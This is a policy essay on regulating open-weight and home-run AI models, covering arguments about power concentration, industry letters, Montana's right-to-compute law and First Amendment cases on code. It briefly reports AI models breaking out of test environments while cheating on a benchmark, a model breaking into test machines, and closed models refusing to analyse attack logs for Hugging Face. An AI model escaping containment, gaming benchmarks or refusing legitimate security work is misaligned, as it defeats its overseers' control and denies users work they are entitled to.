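Vitalik Buterin values home models as protection against a future in which "human thought is controlled by a few central servers" (quoted in Roy, 2024, *Vitalik Buterin Lauds Open Source AI for Decentralization, Here’s Why It’s Key*). He assumes that people will rely on AI for much of what they read, write and decide, and that whoever runs the AI could abuse that reliance. An open model on a home computer gives people an alternative to those central servers.

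Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, makes a longer version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). It responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most advanced models. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model won't be misused, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer. He concludes that a regulator who insists on a guarantee will keep the weights from the public and allow access only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT.

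The few people who have the weights can then do things their customers can't, such as retraining the model or using it to build a better one, so their lead grows. Everyone else who wants power will try to join those companies, steal the weights, or build their own model, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million. He fears that such a large imbalance of power would end in violence or subservience. Howard acknowledges that his argument depends on AI becoming extremely powerful. If it doesn't, he thinks licensing would be unnecessary and might let some companies capture their regulator, but society could tolerate that.

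The best reply is that weak local models can't offset the power of far stronger closed ones. Howard wants the public to have the most powerful models, but an exemption for small ones would leave the most powerful with the few who already control them. If home models are also about a year behind on long tasks, they can complete tasks only about a tenth as long as the best public models can. A company can also run far more copies than a home user can. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is about as fast as 470,000 top gaming cards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries most about an authoritarian government secretly training a model for its army and security service, and local models would do very little to counter that.

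This reply works better against Howard than against Buterin, who is mainly worried about dependence. A person who wants to get away from a chatbot that slants its answers needs only a model that is good enough for the conversation, even if a company has a much better one. Hugging Face faced this kind of dependence in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into its systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that closed commercial models refused to analyse the logs of the attack because of security concerns, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself. A household has weaker computers than Hugging Face, but if it ran its own model, no provider could refuse its requests either.

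The hedge depends on large companies continuing to publish weights, because people at home can't train these models. Slater points out that open-source licences generally stop a developer from withdrawing permission from people who already have a copy. If publication stopped, home users would keep the models they had but fall further behind every year.

### The companies behind the open-weight letter

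Much of the technology industry took up the argument about concentration in July 2026, in an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just come close to matching the leading American models. The letter had 25 signers when it appeared on 24 July and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia promoted the letter heavily, but Willison says in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that Microsoft shepherded it.

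The signers argue that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates "single points of failure". They concede that a developer loses control of weights once they are public, and that modified versions are hard to trace, but reply that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

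Most signers also have a commercial reason to want open weights.

| Signers | Examples | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and computer makers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell, Lenovo | People need hardware to run the models |
| Cloud companies | Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave | Customers rent servers to run them |
| Developers of open models | Meta, Mistral | Freedom to publish |
| Makers of software for local models | Ollama, LM Studio | Their products need weights to run |
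| Businesses that use AI | DoorDash, Uber, Spotify | Lower prices and a choice of supplier |
| Investors in start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Start-ups can skip expensive training |

OpenAI's and Google's signatures are harder to explain, because both companies mostly sell access to closed models. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named them, along with Anthropic, as the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google may have signed because they agreed with the letter, or because they disliked how noticeable their absence was.

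In a reply explaining Anthropic's absence, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and speaks well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable ones entirely. He disputes the signers' assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and worries that the opposite is true in biology. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in mandatory testing, since it competes with open models and could meet the requirement more easily than most of their developers.

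The letter is less useful to home users than its list of signers suggests. It is mostly about businesses, universities, hospitals and public agencies, and it proposes neither a limit on model size or ability nor an exemption for personal use.

### Regulating uses and leaving tools alone

Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, objected in 2023 to the EU's plan to regulate foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their products. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he said in a statement that Willison reproduces. Mensch saw language models as a more advanced tool of the same kind as the programming language C. People write malware in C, and governments respond by banning malware and strengthening networks, not by regulating C. Mistral publishes open-weight models, so the rules would have applied to its products.

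Howard argues that a model is a mathematical function that does nothing until someone uses it, so developing one can't be harmful in itself. If someone misuses a general-purpose tool, the law normally punishes that person and not the toolmaker, unless the toolmaker was negligent. He would rather protect the places where damage can happen. For example, if benchtop DNA printers could make a dangerous pathogen, securing all of them would be a big job, but much smaller and less invasive than restricting every computer. He would also require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

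This is right for crimes such as fraud and blackmail, where a court can order the offender to repay the victims, but the argument is weaker for irreversible harm such as a pandemic. The threat of damages also stops growing once they exceed what a person owns, so someone with $50,000 in assets can lose no more for causing $1 billion of damage than for causing $1 million. Governments therefore control access to explosives and dangerous pathogens in advance, although most people who want them are harmless.

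The comparison with C also fits less well now. A programmer who writes malware in C has to know how the attack works, but Qwen3.6-27B chose its own steps when it broke into Palisade Research's test machines. Mensch said that nothing in the behaviour of foundation models justified changing the rules. That may have been true in 2023, but it depends on what particular models can do, so someone has to check it again as models improve. His argument is a good reason to exempt weak models, but not dangerous ones.

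### Montana's right to compute

Some American legislators want to settle the matter by giving people a legal right to own and use computers. Montana was the first state to do so, in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any government restriction on people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The term includes hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so it covers a local model and the computer it runs on.

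A compelling interest is one "of the highest order" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. The Act gives four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
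- preventing nuisances from data centres

Preventing a biological attack isn't on the list, but the list isn't exhaustive, and a court is unlikely to call that interest trivial. The dispute would be over whether a particular rule was narrow enough. A ban on every model above 1 billion parameters would probably fail, while a rule that a developer must test a model trained on virus genomes before publishing it would have a much better chance.

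The right is weaker than it sounds. It binds the state, its counties and its cities, but by its own terms the Act doesn't override federal law, so a federal limit on home models would still apply in Montana. A later Montana legislature could also pass a conflicting statute. To prevent this, the Act declares that the right is already part of the state constitution's protections for property and free expression, but judges would have to agree. For now, the right mostly restrains local governments and state agencies.

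Other states have been slow to follow. New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment on 7 January 2026 (LegiScan's *NH CACR6*, 2025). A separate bill there, based on the same idea, was sent to "interim study" and didn't become law (Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). In Ohio, a House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026 (date from FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, 2025), but the full House hadn't passed it by August. South Carolina also has a bill, and one in Idaho died in committee.

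Barkley and Chinault, who promote these laws at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, give the example of a family that needs special approval because its home AI system is too powerful. They cite California's SB 1047 as a step in that direction but admit that its thresholds were meant for the largest developers. No American law now requires a family to get such approval.

Critics think companies would benefit most. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that Montana's law is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts legislation for states to copy. It also reports that such laws could make it harder for towns to regulate data centres. The Act applies the same test to a company's servers as to a teenager's gaming computer. To protect mainly individuals, a state could limit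 the right to equipment that people own for personal use.

### What courts have decided about code

People who say that publishing weights is protected speech usually begin with *Bernstein v. United States*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export rules required permission from the State Department, which refused to let him publish either the source code or his paper explaining the algorithm. Bernstein won in the district court. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then agreed that source code can be speech under the First Amendment, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another.

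The panel's opinion no longer has legal force. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, explains that the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and that the State Department settled before the rehearing. Other courts have used similar reasoning, though. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit applied the First Amendment to a program for unlocking DVDs but still upheld an order against distributing the program.

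Rozenshtein thinks weights fall outside this protection. Programmers can read source code, but even experts can't interpret billions of numbers without running the model or analysing it with other software. The numbers work mainly as instructions to a machine. He allows for exceptions, such as publishing weights as a political protest. A ban might also violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even though they don't read its code. But most people use models in the cloud, he says, and don't need the weights. That argument is weak for people who want to run a model locally, because they do need them.

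Several later scholars agree with him about weights. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, argue that sharing them is conduct, not speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still class restrictions on open release as a prior restraint, which is a requirement to get government permission before publishing. American courts treat prior restraints with great suspicion.

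On the other side, Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued to the federal government that the First Amendment limits its power to restrict the publication and use of open models. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the amendment protects what models write, disputing an early ruling that cast doubt on this. Such protection would more directly help people who use models than people who publish them.

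In the closest recent case, the company Defense Distributed sued over a New Jersey law that made it a crime to give files for printing a firearm to anyone without a gun manufacturer's licence. Circuit Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company lost because it hadn't given the court enough facts to tell which kind of code its files contained. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article, reports that the court set out a new five-factor test for future cases. A publisher of weights would struggle to meet a test about expression if Rozenshtein is right that people don't use weights to communicate.

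None of these cases involved model weights, so the question is open. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". The Court asked New Jersey in September to respond, and a request to extend the deadline to 25 November followed in October (Supreme Court, *No. 26-184*, 2026). Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants supporters of open AI to look for good test cases and stop relying on the slogan that code is speech.

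Even if publishers fully won the argument that weights are speech, that wouldn't create an exemption specific to small models, because the weights of a 405B model would be speech too. Size or ability would matter only when the government had to justify its restriction, which would be much harder for a model that can't do serious damage.

### Where a rule could take hold

To restrict a local model, a government would need somewhere to apply the rule, whatever rights people have. The table covers the case where many people already have copies.

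| Where | What the rule requires | Intrusion on people at home | Effect on copies already in circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests or a licence before release | Almost none | None |
| Download host | Removing the file | Small, if the host doesn't identify users | Makes new copies harder to find |
| Chip seller | Recording or limiting sales | Moderate | Very little |
| Device | Blocking or reporting banned models | Severe | Large, but only on computers with the control |
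| User | Not possessing the model | Severe, if police search for it | Mostly removes law-abiding people's copies |

A rule for developers is the least intrusive, but it needs cooperation from abroad. Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to testing for biological weapons risks, since those weapons threaten China too.

New Jersey's dispute with Defense Distributed is one example of how the law can change what an identifiable distributor is willing to do. When the state's attorney general threatened to sue in July 2018, the company took its files offline and began mailing them to customers on USB drives. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute such files to unlicensed residents. The company has published online again since 2020, but it screens visitors and excludes New Jersey residents who lack a federal firearms licence.

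It would do much less about strangers who pass a file to one another. A 100-megabit connection can send the 16 GB of a quantised 32B model in about 21 minutes. If the authorities somehow destroyed 99.9% of a million copies, 1,000 would remain, and any one of them could be copied to replace the rest. A hosting site can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its digital fingerprint, but quantising the model or fine-tuning it slightly changes the fingerprint.

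Limiting chip sales is difficult because people use the same graphics cards for games. Howard wrote in 2023 that the world had more computing power deployed for gaming than for AI. A register of buyers would therefore list mostly gamers, and it would omit everyone who already owned a suitable card. The register might help identify someone collecting hundreds of cards to train a model, which is closer to the aim of the treaty proposals for data-centre chips.

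Howard goes further and says that limits on training compute are impossible to enforce, because volunteers could pool their home computers over the internet, as they did for the protein research project Folding@home. He admits that organising such a project would be difficult. His claim still seems too strong, because home connections are slow and a project that recruits thousands of strangers is hard to hide.

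Controls on the device would be more effective, and much worse for its owner. A manufacturer could build computers that block unapproved models or report them. But running a model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, which games and photo editors also do, so the control would have to inspect the owner's files and programs to tell them apart. Every manufacturer would have to include the control, because people who wanted to avoid it would buy from any that didn't. Computers sold before the rule would lack it for as long as they lasted.

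Such a control would also flag many innocent people. Suppose it checks 100 million computers, 10,000 of which hold a banned model, and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 100,000 innocent owners, or about ten for each owner of a banned model. Howard quotes Yo Shavit's research on monitoring large training runs through chips. Shavit wrote that exhaustive enforcement "would require surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", which he called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

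Countries could in principle make it a crime to possess a banned model, as many already do with images of child abuse. Police would usually discover the model only after something else had led them to the computer. If they also found evidence of a planned attack, the offence could still help by letting them act before anyone was hurt. But a lesser charge won't deter someone willing to commit mass murder. The people most likely to delete their copies are those with something to lose and a legitimate use for the model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis and authorised security testing among such uses. It warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without keeping advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

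### Why strict rules usually stop short of the home

Howard believes that strict rules for developers lead to strict rules for everyone. He writes that governments would need "global surveillance of all computers" to make them work. If that were true, anyone who wanted to license frontier laboratories would also have to accept inspections of home computers.

Most people who favour strict rules for large models reject that conclusion, because a rule can be worth having even if some people escape it. A company that trains a frontier model needs thousands of chips, a building to house them and a lot of money, so a regulator can find it. A hobbyist with one graphics card escapes the regulator but can't train such a model. Even MIRI's treaty would let people keep using the models they have. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, is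 also about the most advanced work. According to Willison's summary, the signers want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

There is also little to gain from searching one person's home. If 100,000 people have a model and the police seize one copy, anyone who wants the model can still get it, but the person whose home they searched has completely lost their privacy. The case for a search is stronger when the police already have reason to investigate someone, and an ordinary warrant covers that case.

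Howard's warning becomes more convincing as home models improve. If simply running a model on a gaming card could help a novice cause a catastrophe, leaving individuals alone would keep that ability in circulation, and governments would be under great pressure to use the intrusive measures. This is the best argument for critics who would grant no exemption. They can say that because nobody can police the copies after release, the check before release should be strictest for the models that anyone can run. That would put the burden on developers and spare home users from surveillance.

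The Tech Policy Press article that calls for "no exemptions" is about open-source AI, and regulators could deny open models special treatment while still exempting weak models of every kind. Refusing to exempt any model is harder to defend. Under PauseAI's proposed limit of 1 billion parameters, for example, officials would spend most of their time approving harmless models. Amodei's version avoids this by requiring tests only for sufficiently capable models, though someone still has to decide which models those are.
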